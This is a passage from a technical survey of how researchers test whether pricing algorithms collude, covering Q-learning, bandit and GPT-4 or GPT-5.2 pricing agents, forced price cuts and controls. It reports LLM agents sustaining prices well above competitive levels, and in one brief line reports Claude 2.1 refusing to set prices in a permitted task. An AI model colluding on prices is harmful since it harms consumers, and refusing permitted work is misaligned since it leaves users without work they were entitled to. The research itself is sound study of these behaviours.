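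Profit gains are nearly the same in the four-firm market (0.56) and the market where a third firm comes and goes (0.58), but cutting the price is almost never profitable in the first and is profitable more often than not in the second. Agents in the second market therefore charge high prices even though their rivals do not punish price cuts effectively. This shows that the same learning algorithm can produce high prices with or without effective punishment.

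### Computing the best response

A forced cut tests one departure from the settled price. Calvano and colleagues also checked every alternative at once. They could do this because a Q-learning agent's final strategy is fully known and lists one price for each of 225 situations.

They freeze B's list. A then faces an ordinary decision problem with no uncertainty, since each price it might charge leads to a known profit and a known next situation. If $\sigma_B(s)$ is the price B charges in situation $s$, the true long-run value of charging $a$ there is

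$$Q(s,a)=\pi_A\big(a,\sigma_B(s)\big)+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad s'=\big(a,\sigma_B(s)\big)$$

Solving these equations gives A's best response, which the researchers compare with what A actually does. Then they freeze A and repeat the exercise for B. (For agents without a table to solve, researchers can approximate this by retraining one agent against a frozen rival.)

An agent can meet two standards. The lower one requires its price to be optimal in the situations that occur once the run has settled. If both agents meet it, they are in a Nash equilibrium on the path of play. The higher standard, which game theorists call subgame perfection, requires optimal prices in all 225 situations, including those that arise only after an agent departs from the settled prices.

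The lower standard was met in 50.5 percent of sessions. The share was 67 percent when both agents charged constant prices, 29 percent with two-period cycles and under 3 percent with longer cycles. The other sessions often missed it narrowly, because the ideal price lay between two prices on the list. Across all sessions, agents lost an average of only 0.2 percent of their discounted profit by not playing a best response. Very few sessions met the higher standard, although the average loss over all situations was still below 2 percent.

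The average loss of 0.2 percent is stronger evidence than it looks. If B charged 1.78 whatever A did, A could charge 1.61 forever and earn 0.355 per period instead of 0.323, so staying at 1.78 would cost A about 9 percent of its best attainable profit. If even a tenth of the sessions had been stuck at that price with unresponsive agents, the average loss would have been close to 1 percent. The equilibrium sessions provide even clearer evidence. Their average profit gain was 0.854, compared with 0.849 for all sessions, so the high prices do not depend on sessions in which agents made mistakes. When prices are that far above Nash and neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour, the rival's rule must make undercutting costly.

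Harrington's definition of collusion also requires punishments to be credible, so it matters that the agents' strategies are rarely subgame perfect. Their punishments are severe enough to deter price cuts, but B's response to a cut is usually near-optimal rather than optimal.

### A stable system also returns to rest

The main objection to the forced-cut test is that the price pattern may have nothing to do with deterrence. Once the two agents' strategies have settled, they determine this period's prices from last period's. If this system is stable, prices return to their resting point after any disturbance, so a dip followed by a recovery might show only that the forced cut disturbed a stable system.

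Price rises help to separate the two readings. If A raises its price from 1.78 to 1.93 for one period while B stays at 1.78, A's profit falls from 0.323 to 0.260 and B's rises to 0.397. B therefore has nothing to deter, so if it reacts only to punish undercutting, it should keep its price unchanged.

Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that the algorithms punish price rises as well as cuts, even when they have learned prices below the competitive level. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) cites this result in its literature review. Punishment at such low prices is especially hard to explain as collusion, because there is no cartel to defend at a price below Nash.

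Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, reproduced the original pattern after a forced cut and then tried three other interventions, averaging over 80 runs:

- They forced A's price up for a time. B lowered its price, although holding it would have won B more customers.
- They forced A's price up and held B's price fixed. When A regained control, it charged less than before the rise, although B had done nothing.
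- They fixed A's price just above Nash permanently. B lowered its price at first, but by too little, and lost most of the market.

Grondin and colleagues conclude that the algorithms seem to simply return to their equilibrium price after a shock, without a truly collusive strategy. Of the three results, the permanent cut is the strongest evidence against a sound punishment strategy, since a seller with one would have protected itself by matching the low price.

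This is consistent with the original data. The appendix by Calvano and colleagues shows the average rule the agents follow when both have settled at 1.78. Roughly, each agent charges 1.78 if both did so last time and much less otherwise. The response is harshest after large price cuts and milder after price rises, but the agents lower their prices in both cases.

Calvano and colleagues offer two arguments against the mechanical reading. First, prices overshoot. When the experimenter cuts A's price by only 2 percent, from 1.78 to 1.74, both agents drop their prices to about 1.55 in the next period. A system that merely drifted back to rest would move up from 1.74. Second, A lowers its own price further in period 2 even though B was still charging 1.78 in period 1. They infer that A anticipates the punishment.

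Overshooting rules out a smooth drift back to 1.78. It is weaker evidence against a lookup table, where neighbouring situations have separate entries and a tiny change in price can lead to a completely different response. The low-price entries might be left over from early training. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel calculate in *Artificial Collusion* that an agent whose rival prices at random does best by charging about 1.58 in every situation, which is close to the roughly 1.55 that B charges after a cut. If agents rarely revisit unfamiliar situations after the random phase, both could drop to such a price after a disturbance of any size. Nobody has shown that the low-price entries arise this way, but this would produce overshooting without any anticipation.

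Their other argument is that harsher punishment goes with higher profit gain. The correlation is 0.76 across the 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation speed, as one would expect if punishment supports high prices. But harshness here means B's percentage price cut, and B ends up near 1.55 from almost any starting price. An agent that falls to 1.55 from 1.93 makes a larger percentage cut than one that falls from 1.70, and it also had a higher profit gain to begin with. Some of the correlation is therefore built into the measure. The correlation would be more convincing if harshness meant how far B's price fell below some fixed level.

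### The critique in *Artificial Collusion*

Den Boer and colleagues object to inferring strategies from price patterns. They point out that the published graphs show averages, which could hide many sessions with no punishment, and they ask for a formal definition of a reward-punishment scheme and a count of the sessions that satisfy it. The share of unprofitable cuts is a count, so it partly meets this request. But a cut can be unprofitable because A prices badly after regaining control, whatever B does. The best-response calculation rules out this explanation by giving A the best possible behaviour after any cut.

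They also construct a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Each firm can charge only the monopoly price ("high") or the Nash price ("low"), and remembers one period:

| Own last price, rival's last price | Firm 1 charges | Firm 2 charges |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | High |
| High, low | High | Low |
| Low, high | Low | High |
| Low, low | High | High |

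The test starts with both prices high and forces firm 1 to charge the low price once. In the next period both firms charge the low price, and after that both return to the high one, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. Firm 1 earns 0.368 and then 0.223, instead of 0.337 twice, so the cut is unprofitable for any discount factor above 0.27.

The example works only because the experimenter cut firm 1's price. If firm 2 charges the low price instead, firm 1 keeps charging the high one, so firm 2 could undercut it forever and earn 0.368 every period. Forcing a price cut on firm 2 as well would reveal this, and so would the best-response calculation. Experimenters should therefore test both agents in every run.

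In the same two-price market, den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and classified the final strategies. In 41 percent of the simulations, both firms used win-stay-lose-shift, under which a firm charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. Another 2 percent ended with both firms using grim trigger, and 4 percent with both always charging the low price. The remaining 53 percent were not equilibria by their definition. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so strategy pairs outside the collusive equilibria must account for at least 30 of those percentage points.

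Their definition is strict, because it requires the best response in every situation. A pair of tit-for-tat strategies, which copy the rival's last price, would fail it. At a discount factor of 0.95, neither of two tit-for-tat sellers charging the high price gains by cutting it. But after both have charged the low price, each would do better to go back up, and tit-for-tat doesn't. Such a pair would belong to the 53 percent even though each seller's reaction deters the other from cutting. The simulations do not show how many pairs of this kind there were. For the original market with 15 prices, Den Boer and colleagues argue that the evidence does not prove collusive equilibria, and that a substantial share of the high prices may not come from them. They don't claim that almost all of the final strategies there are non-collusive.

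They also argue that a small loss from not best-responding shows only that agents are near some equilibrium, which need not be collusive. This is true of the loss alone, since two agents charging the Nash price also lose nothing. But agents in the original study also had a profit gain of about 0.85, and at prices that high, an agent facing an unresponsive rival would give up far more than 0.2 percent by not best-responding.

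Despite these caveats, most agents that have settled on a high price in the baseline duopoly would lose profit by cutting it, because of how the rival would respond. This is enough for genuine collusion as defined here, which requires that punishment make price cuts unprofitable but doesn't require that agents respond only to cuts. A human cartel could likewise agree to start a price war after any unexpected price.

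Calvano and colleagues' stronger descriptions are less well supported. The responses are not specific to undercutting, the threats are only approximately credible, and "systematically" is too strong for strategies that form an equilibrium in half the sessions. Epivent and Lambin's result also limits what punishment can explain, because a rule that lowers prices after any change discourages departures from whatever price the agents have reached, including one that is too low. Such a rule can explain why a high price lasts, but the learning process has to explain why the agents settled on it.

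### Forcing a price rise as well as a cut

The natural control is to force price changes in both directions. The experimenter makes two copies of the same settled run, forces one agent to cut its price in the first and raise it by the same amount in the second, then repeats the test with the other agent. The rival's responses to the cut and the rise are more informative together than either is alone.

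| B after a cut | B after a rise | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | B does not react, so nothing protects the high price |
| Lower | No change | B reacts specifically to undercutting |
| Lower | Higher | B follows A's price |
| Lower | Lower | B reacts to any departure from the settled prices |

Q-learning agents mostly belong in the last row. For agents in that row, a graph of the response to a price cut isn't evidence that the response has a purpose. Whether they are colluding still depends on the profitability condition, which tests whether a cut is profitable. The third row needs the same test, since a seller that always follows its rival's price can also make undercutting unprofitable.

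*Artificial Collusion* also recommends permanent price rises and cuts. A permanent cut by A shows whether B keeps its price low for as long as A does, or drifts back up and lets A take its customers. A one-period cut cannot show this because A stops undercutting almost at once.

Another control tests whether the reaction differs from that of an untrained agent. Conjeaud and colleagues forced random price cuts on trained agents and on agents that had updated their tables only once, whose reactions were therefore essentially arbitrary. They measured the similarity of the resulting price paths with a method that matches paths of the same shape even when one is slower, and used a clustering program to group them without labels for which agents had been trained. When both agents updated their prices at the same moments, the trained reactions formed a tight group with the familiar drop and recovery.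 When the agents updated at independent random times and observed only the rival's average price since their own last update, the program could hardly separate trained from untrained reactions, and the profit index was barely above that of random play.

This method compares individual reactions, so it addresses the objection that averages can hide sessions without punishment. It shows that the pattern comes from learning rather than from the starting values. But a learned return to the resting price would produce a tight cluster just as easily as learned punishment would, so the method complements a forced price increase but cannot replace it.

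### When the rival's actions are hidden

All of these tests assume that B can see what A charged. In some markets, a firm observes only the overall market price, which also moves with demand. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) placed Q-learning agents in such a market, adapted from a 1984 model by Green and Porter.

Two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price is a demand number minus their total output. Each period, the demand number is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Competing firms would each produce 100 units and earn 10,000 on average, while firms in a cartel would each produce 75 and earn 11,250. Each agent chooses its output based only on last period's market price.

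Suppose both firms are producing the cartel amount of 75. The price is 160 if demand is good and 140 if it is bad. If A secretly raises its output to 95, its expected profit for that period rises to 12,350. When demand is good, the price is then 140, the same price B would have seen if demand had been bad and A had not cheated. About a third of the possible prices leave a firm similarly unsure what its rival did.

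The forced test has to change in several ways. The experimenter makes A produce more instead of charging less. A single path no longer gives A's loss, because luck with demand affects every period, so the comparison must use the average discounted profit over many draws:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{\,t-1}\pi_{A,t}\;\Big|\;\text{forced output}\right]\;<\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{\,t-1}\pi_{A,t}\;\Big|\;\text{no intervention}\right]$$

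Price wars will also break out when nobody has cheated. This is part of how collusion works here, although in the perfectly observed duopoly a reaction to anything other than a price cut is a reason for suspicion. If B ignored every low price that bad demand could explain, A's cheating would go unpunished whenever demand was good. B's rule also depends only on last period's price, so B has to treat a price of 140 the same way whatever caused it. The useful comparison is between B's reactions to low and high prices. A price war after an unusually high price would not deter overproduction, so it would point to a mechanical reaction, just as a lower price after a forced rise does in the standard market.

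Calzolari and colleagues found that low prices triggered price wars, whether the cause was a rival's extra output or weak demand. The price wars were harshest at the start and faded over several periods, even though the agents could remember only one period. Profits stayed well above the competitive level but below the full cartel level. Profits fell further when the market price was a less reliable signal of the rival's output, because deterring hidden cheating then led to more price wars triggered by weak demand.

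## Controls that separate collusion from failure to learn

Punishment depends on memory, concern for the future and the ability to see the rival's price, so researchers can remove one of these and rerun the simulation. If prices stay high, punishment isn't the cause, and the explanation must lie in how the agents learn.

### Removing memory and patience

Calvano and colleagues tried both controls on their Q-learning agents in the standard duopoly. An agent without memory is always in the same situation, so it has 15 entries to learn instead of 3,375. Two such agents had a profit gain below 5 percent. When agents kept their memory but put less weight on future profits, their profit gain fell from over 80 percent at the usual δ of 0.95 to 16 percent at 0.35. Agents that compete as fully as the price list allows can have a profit gain of 12 percent, so 16 percent is close to competition.

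When the researchers lowered δ further, the profit gain rose slightly. Punishment can't explain this, because a threat to tomorrow's profit carries less weight as δ falls. But δ also affects how an agent learns. Each update combines this period's profit with δ times the agent's own estimate for the next situation. That estimate changes slowly and makes up most of the entry at a δ of 0.95, while recent profits make up most of it at a low δ. If an agent with a learning rate of 0.15 keeps charging the same price in the same situation, an old error in its entry halves after about 92 updates at a δ of 0.95, 7 at 0.35 and 4 at zero. A very impatient agent therefore relies on its last few profits, which are mostly noise while the rival is still pricing at random. Because lowering δ changes both the agent's patience and how it learns, small changes in profit gain at the bottom of the range are weak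 evidence about collusion.

In *Q-learning Agents in a Cournot Oligopoly Model* (2008), Waltman and Kaymak had Q-learning agents choose how much to produce. The agents produced less than the Nash output, and those with neither memory nor concern for the future produced even less. These last agents cannot punish rivals, so something other than punishment must explain their low output.

These controls are more informative when prices stay high than when they fall. Removing memory makes the table 225 times smaller, so each agent gets far more practice with each price, and prices could fall because the agents learn better. For the standard duopoly, the best-response calculation addresses this problem by showing that most agents would gain almost nothing by changing their behaviour.

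*Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (Calvano et al., 2023) distinguishes genuine collusion from spurious collusion. Collusion is spurious when algorithms reach supracompetitive prices even though collusion is impossible by design, as when they have no memory, or cannot be an equilibrium, as when they ignore the future. The paper attributes the difference largely to how much and in what way the agents experiment.

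### Learning only from the price charged

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) tests agents that neither condition on past prices nor value future profits. Two sellers offer identical products at a unit cost of 2, and all buyers go to the cheaper one. Buyers will pay at most 10, so the monopoly price is 10. Among the prices the agents can choose, the Nash prices are 2.03 and 2.13. Each agent keeps one profit estimate per price and always charges the price with the highest estimate. In 100 runs, the agents settled at a median price of 8.34, and never below 5.06.

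At 8.34 each seller earns 3.17. If one undercut the other by one step of 0.10, it would win every buyer and earn about 6.24. It doesn't learn this because it updates only the estimate for the price it just charged.

All estimates start between 10 and 20, above the largest possible profit of 8, so each price at first earns less than its estimate and the agent switches to another. If its rival undercuts it, it sells nothing and lowers its estimate for that price again. Eventually both sellers charge the same price in the same period, split the buyers, and each earn more than their estimates for any other price. Both then keep that price, so the low estimates for other prices are never corrected. In one run, this took 1,645 periods and the final price was 8.89.

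Asker and colleagues then let the agents calculate, after each period, what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. All 100 runs ended at 2.13, after about 105 periods.

### A two-price example

The same thing happens with two prices in the standard duopoly, the Nash price of 1.473 ("low") and the monopoly price of 1.925 ("high"). The demand formula gives these profits for one seller:

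| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges low | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| Seller charges high | 0.118 | 0.337 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does, so a seller that ignores the future should always charge it. Suppose both sellers initially estimate a profit of 0.36 from the low price and 0.30 from the high one. Each charges the price with the higher estimate, then replaces that estimate with the average of its old value and the profit it earned.

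| Period | Both charge | Profit of each | New estimate, low | New estimate, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 0.223 | 0.291 | 0.300 |
| 2 | High | 0.337 | 0.291 | 0.319 |
| 3 | High | 0.337 | 0.291 | 0.328 |

From period 2 on, both sellers charge the high price. The estimate for the high price approaches 0.337, which is correct as long as the rival also charges it. The estimate for the low price stays at 0.291, although that price would now earn 0.368.

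If the sellers instead update both estimates at the end of period 1, each calculates that the high price would have earned 0.118 against a rival charging the low price. Each then lowers its estimate for the high price from 0.30 to 0.209. The low price still looks better, so both sellers keep charging it.

### Do experiments or more rivals help?

Random experiments can free a seller stuck at the high price. In the example, a seller that randomly tries the low price once earns 0.368 and raises its estimate of the low price's profit to 0.330. A second try raises the estimate to 0.349, above the 0.337 the seller earns at the high price, so it switches to the low price.

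Random experiments helped less than one might expect in the larger market. Asker and colleagues added them for 10,000 periods, twice as long as the agents had needed to settle without them. Even when agents experimented most, still pricing at random about 40 percent of the time at the end, the median final price was 4.15, about twice the Nash price. Agents programmed only with the fact that demand falls as price rises did far better, because they could rule out some estimates without trying the corresponding prices.

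Calvano and colleagues' memoryless agents came much closer to Nash, probably in part because they had far more time to experiment. Their runs lasted hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

Adding sellers also helps, because more of them have to settle on the same price at once. Asker and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of sellers:

| Sellers | Median final price | Runs ending above Nash |
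|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.39 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.84 | 71.5% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 19.9% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.1% |

If prices fall as sellers are added, that is weak evidence of collusion, because prices also fall among sellers that can't form a cartel.

The two kinds of collusion can also occur together. When Asker and colleagues gave their agents memory and concern for the future, even agents that updated every price settled on prices above Nash, partly because of threats resembling a trigger strategy. But a comparison with agents that could not react to past prices showed that a significant part of the markup did not come from punishment.

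### Experiments that happen at the same time

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, removed sight of the rival. Their sellers observe only their own profits and use UCB, the bandit algorithm that makes no random choices. UCB gives each price an index, which in its basic form is

$$\text{index}=\text{average profit at this price}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the number of the period and $n$ is how often the seller has charged the price. The seller charges the price with the highest index. The square root is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried.

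With two prices and no noise, Hansen and colleagues prove that two UCB sellers always end up charging the high price almost all the time. Each seller tries both prices once in the first two periods. Their records are then identical, even if they tried the prices in opposite order, because each has charged the low price once against a high one and the high price once against a low one. Identical records lead to identical choices from the third period on. Each seller still tests the low price now and then, but always in the same period as its rival, so it learns that the low price earns 0.223 rather than the 0.368 it would earn if its rival charged the high price.

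In their simulations, the sellers chose among 91 prices for two million periods. Costs were zero, and a seller's sales were

$$0.48-0.9\,p+0.6\,p'$$

where $p$ is its own price and $p'$ its rival's. The Nash price is 0.40 and the monopoly price 0.80. A seller that raises its price by 0.10 alone loses 0.09 in sales, but if both raise their prices together, each loses only 0.03. A seller that sees only joint changes would therefore conclude that its sales are $0.48-0.3p$. The price that maximises profit on that curve is 0.80, exactly the monopoly price. Against a rival that stayed at 0.80, a price of 0.53 would earn a third more.

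When profits contained little random noise, prices ended close to 0.80. With a lot of noise they ended close to 0.40, because the sellers had different luck and their experiments no longer coincided. Hansen and colleagues also controlled the overlap directly. When both sellers picked a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise the price with the best average profit, prices ended near Nash at every noise level. When one seller copied the other's price, they ended at the monopoly level every time. This is good evidence that the overlap causes the high prices.

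It also shows a limit of hiding the rival's price as a control. These sellers cannot punish a price cut because they keep no record from which they could recognise one. An agent that remembered its own sales could notice a sudden loss of customers and react to it, even without seeing the rival's price.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) extends the two-price result to other bandit algorithms. If both sellers keep making random choices at a steady rate, high prices never last in the long run. If the randomness fades, high prices sometimes last, depending on what happened early on. If both sellers use the same kind of deterministic rule, high prices always last. Small differences, such as those from random tie-breaking in UCB, may not prevent this.

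What matters, according to Douglas and colleagues, is how often a seller's rival charges the same price in the same period. The two-price table shows how large this overlap has to be. Suppose the rival matches the seller's price in a share $s$ of periods, whichever price the seller charges. The high price then has the better average when

$$0.337\,s+0.118\,(1-s)>0.223\,s+0.368\,(1-s)$$

which holds when $s$ is above about 0.69. If the two sellers' choices were unrelated and each price equally common, $s$ would be 0.5 and the low price would look better, as it should.

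Firms have little reason to choose the safe algorithms. A seller that never stops making random choices keeps losing profit on bad prices, and Douglas and colleagues point out that the algorithms that can end in high prices work better for a seller with no rival.

### Spontaneous coupling

Two learners can fall into step even if their experiments are random and independent. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling. Their Q-learning agents have no memory of past prices and never stop making occasional random choices. With two prices, the agents go through a cycle:

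1. Both charge the high price, and their estimates for it are high.
2. One agent happens to try the low price, earns more, and after enough such experiments switches to it.
3. The rival loses customers and soon switches too.
4. With both prices low, profits fall, and so do the estimates for the low price. The estimates for the high price hardly change, because the agents now rarely charge it.
5. The estimates for the low price drop below those for the high price at about the same time for both agents, and both go back to the high price.

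The agents usually charge the high price. A chart of their prices would look like that of a cartel with occasional price wars, although neither agent has any memory of its rival's past prices.

The cycle depends on outdated estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza show that it disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed, including those it rarely charges.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that steady randomness prevents lasting high prices. The results probably differ because the agents treat old data differently. The bandits in Douglas and colleagues' study average every profit they have earned at a price, so each new observation changes the estimate less. A Q-learning agent with a fixed learning rate gives recent profits the same weight however long it has been running, so its estimates never stop moving and the cycle can continue.

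### What happens when sellers reprice at different times

Step 5 of the cycle requires both agents to move at about the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this by varying how often the two agents updated their prices simultaneously. Memoryless Q-learning agents in the standard duopoly hardly colluded when they updated independently. In one run with two prices, the agents updated together 100,000 times and then began updating independently. The cycle stopped, and the agents ended up charging the low price most of the time.

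The two-price example gives the same result if the sellers take turns. After period 1, only one seller at a time may change its price. The first switches to the high price while its rival still charges the low one, earns 0.118 and lowers its estimate to 0.209. A few periods later the other seller tries the high price alone, with the same result. From period 9 on, both charge the low price.

(The terms can be confusing here. Asker and colleagues call learning "asynchronous" when an agent updates only the price it charged, whereas Conjeaud and colleagues use the word for sellers that update at different times.)

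Staggered timing is a useful control because it removes what spurious collusion needs but leaves punishment possible. Removing memory does the reverse. When Conjeaud and colleagues gave the agents memory and let them see the rival's current price, profits stayed very high even with fully independent timing, and the agents still responded to price cuts by lowering their prices and then raising them again. This did not happen when the agents saw only the rival's average price. A researcher who staggers the updates should therefore keep current prices visible, or both kinds of collusion may disappear.

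### Learning rules that reach the Nash price

Some memoryless learners avoid getting stuck. Bichler and colleagues prove that mean-based algorithms converge to the Nash price or to a neighbouring price on the list. The proof covers identical sellers under three standard kinds of demand, including logit. Mean-based algorithms almost never pick a price whose average profit is clearly worse than another's. The average includes what each price would have earned in periods when the seller charged something else, information that Asker and colleagues' stuck agents lacked.

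An algorithm can estimate this average without the demand formula. Exp3, a common mean-based algorithm, chooses prices at random with changing probabilities and divides each profit by the probability of choosing the price that earned it. Profit from a price with a 1 percent chance is multiplied by 100, which makes up for the periods when the algorithm charged a different price.

In the experiments, three widely used bandit algorithms (Exp3, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling) converged to Nash, unlike identical copies of UCB. So the market itself doesn't push simple learners towards high prices, and an experimenter can use one of the three as a baseline for what competent learning achieves with the same information.

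### Can a language model find the competitive price?

The controls are harder to apply to LLM pricing agents. A researcher can leave the price history and the model's notes out of the prompt, but this also removes the model's information about demand. The researcher can instruct the model to maximise only the current period's profit, but the model may not then behave like a Q-learning agent with a δ of zero.

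Researchers often test whether the model can price competently. In one test, the model is the only seller, and researchers check whether it finds the monopoly price, as Fish and colleagues do before their main experiment. In another, the model sets a price once against a rival, and researchers check whether it picks the Nash price. A model that fails either test may be setting high prices by mistake.

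Passing the monopoly test is only limited evidence that an agent can learn to price against a rival. When Asker and colleagues let their memoryless agent price alone, it found the monopoly price in every run, but it got stuck far above the Nash price when it faced a copy of itself. The UCB sellers also pass this test. A monopolist's profit depends only on its own price, so the test leaves out the cause of spurious collusion, a rival that is learning at the same time.

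The one-shot test comes closer, because the model has to account for a rival. A model that picks the Nash price there can clearly recognize that undercutting is profitable. But if the prompt supplies the demand formula, the test measures whether the model can do the calculation, not whether it can infer demand from 100 periods of sales.

### The best-response argument in a Cournot market

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested competence in the repeated market itself. Two firms each choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The price is 300 divided by total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 150 units, invests the maximum of 15, and earns 60 at a price of 1. The agents see their own past decisions, total output, prices and profits, and can leave notes for themselves.

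This market has no monopoly benchmark. Total revenue is always 300, however little the firms produce, so their joint profit keeps rising as output shrinks. Deshpande and Jacobson therefore report prices relative to Nash.

GPT-4 reached the Nash outcome in all three runs against a rival that always played Nash, and in all three against a program that always played the best response to the previous period. In nine runs between two GPT-4 agents, average prices over the last 50 periods ranged from about 10 percent to more than 80 percent above Nash.

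To rule out failed optimisation, the researchers calculated what would happen if both firms switched to best responses in every situation that arose in the nine runs. Output came within 1 percent of Nash after three steps on average. They conclude that the agents restricted output deliberately.

This doesn't follow. With full investment the unit cost is 0.50, and a firm's best response to a rival producing $Q$ units is

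$$q=\sqrt{600\,Q}-Q$$

The table applies this rule to both firms from three starting points.

| Output of each firm at the start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 104 | 146 | 150 |
| 75 | 137 | 150 | 150 |
| 300 | 124 | 149 | 150 |

Calculating best responses leads back to 150 from almost any starting outputs, even random ones. This shows that a program that knows the profit formula can find the Nash output. The calculation can't show whether GPT-4 could have found it too, because GPT-4 doesn't know the formula.

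Deshpande and Jacobson also argue that the agents got the investment decision right and therefore understood the market. Investing the maximum was the best choice in every period of the nine runs, but in some runs the agents invested only about 80 percent of it on average. The choice was also easy, because the formulas make full investment optimal for any firm that produces more than 60 units, and the prompt includes both the limit and a statement that the agent invested that much last time.

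The runs against other rivals are better evidence, since they test GPT-4 itself, but they have three weaknesses. First, three successes in three runs don't rule out a high failure rate. Second, the prompt gives the firm's last output as about 150 units at a price of 1. These are the Nash values, so an agent could reach Nash by repeating them. Third, neither rival was learning. Even the best-response program hardly moved, since it produces between 137 and 150 units whenever GPT-4 produces between 75 and 250. Spurious learners also do well against such rivals. Banchio and Mantegazza note that Q-learning finds the best response to an opponent whose strategy is fixed.

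The prompt also provides some support for the researchers' interpretation. It showed the two GPT-4 agents the Nash output at the start, and in all nine runs they moved away from it in the direction that raised their joint profit. In a market with five firms of different sizes, the four larger firms produced less than their Nash output and the smallest produced more. Because the price was above the Nash level, the smallest firm's best response was to produce more, so at least that agent seems to have responded to its own incentives.

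These results don't show what would happen to a firm that raised its output alone. If both firms produce 75 units, each earns 97.5, and a firm that switched to its best response of 137 units would earn about 110 in that period. Deshpande and Jacobson suggest that either a threat or a kind of trust keeps the agents from switching, but they did not force an agent to raise its output and observe how the other responded. Their experiments also ended in March 2025 and used GPT-4 and its close successors, so they provide little evidence of how current models would behave.

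## Language-model agents: price responses and written reasoning

A Q-learning agent's final strategy is a list of 225 prices, so researchers can read it and calculate the best response to it. An LLM pricing agent has no such list, and its price depends on up to 100 periods of prices, sales and profits, and on notes it wrote in the previous period. Even if each seller used only 15 prices, two sellers could produce about $10^{235}$ price histories of that length. Fish and colleagues also ruled out asking the model how it would respond to a price cut, because earlier research had found language models unreliable at describing their own strategies.

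Forced price cuts are also harder to interpret because a language model's output varies between calls. Fish and colleagues ran their agents at a temperature of 1, at which the model chooses its words partly at random. If an experimenter resets a run and repeats a period without changing anything, the agent may still set a different price. A lower price after a forced cut could therefore be due to chance, so the experimenter needs many repeats or a way to control the randomness.

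LLM agents write down the reasons for their prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), for example, one agent explained that stable pricing "fosters cooperation with Seller 2". Researchers have mostly studied what these agents write and how their prices move in ordinary play, and have only recently begun to force price cuts on them.

### One market, two prompts

Fish and colleagues first had five models each set prices without competitors, to find one that could price competently. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs. GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, Claude Instant and Llama 2 never found it, and two of the three Claude 2.1 runs ended within a few periods because the model refused to set prices.

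In the main experiment, run in December 2023 and January 2024, two GPT-4 agents set prices in the standard duopoly for 300 periods. There were 21 runs with each of two prompts, and the results are averages over the last 50 periods of each run. Both prompts tell the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. The profit prompt (P1 in the paper) also tells it not to do anything that undermines profitability. The sales prompt (P2) instead allows risky or aggressive experiments and reminds the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

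Prices and profits were above the Nash level with both prompts. With the sales prompt, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the Nash price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925, and the profit gain was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profit came close to the monopoly maximum. Neither prompt mentions retaliation or price wars. The difference in prices isn't explained by the sales prompt's statement that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, which the profit prompt omits. When the researchers asked agents with the profit prompt whether this was true, the agents answered yes in all 20 trials.

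The pattern held when demand fluctuated at random and when one firm's product was better than the other's. It also appeared in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If two bidders value an item equally, competition should push their bids up to that value and leave them no profit. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 percent.

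Because GPT-4 is now an old model, the August 2026 version of the paper adds 21 runs with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The runs took place in February 2026 and used only the profit prompt. Prices averaged 1.79 (median 1.72), and the profit gain averaged 0.43 (median 0.60). Two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would have a profit gain of 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between firms, periods or runs. GPT-5.2 still prices well above Nash, but it is less successful at doing so than GPT-4 was with the same prompt.

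Fish and colleagues also tried a verbal version of the patience control, changing the sales prompt to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. Across 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before. This is only weak evidence against punishment as an explanation, because an agent with any discount factor below 1 prefers profit sooner, even one with a δ of 0.99, which is patient enough to sustain the monopoly price. The instruction may even have backfired. The agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as those written under the original sales prompt, and the researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the model think about it more.

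Prices also depend on how the seller connects the model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents in a market with identical products, where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Agents that set one price per period from the full price history, as in the design by Fish and colleagues, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents received only a summary of past results. Every 25 periods, they chose probabilities for a list of prices, and a program used these to draw each period's price. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. The two kinds of agent differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered, but it does show that the model alone doesn't determine whether prices stay high.

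### How closely an agent follows its rival

Fish and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each agent's price depends on the previous period's prices:

$$p_t=f+g\,p_{t-1}+r\,p'_{t-1}+e_t$$

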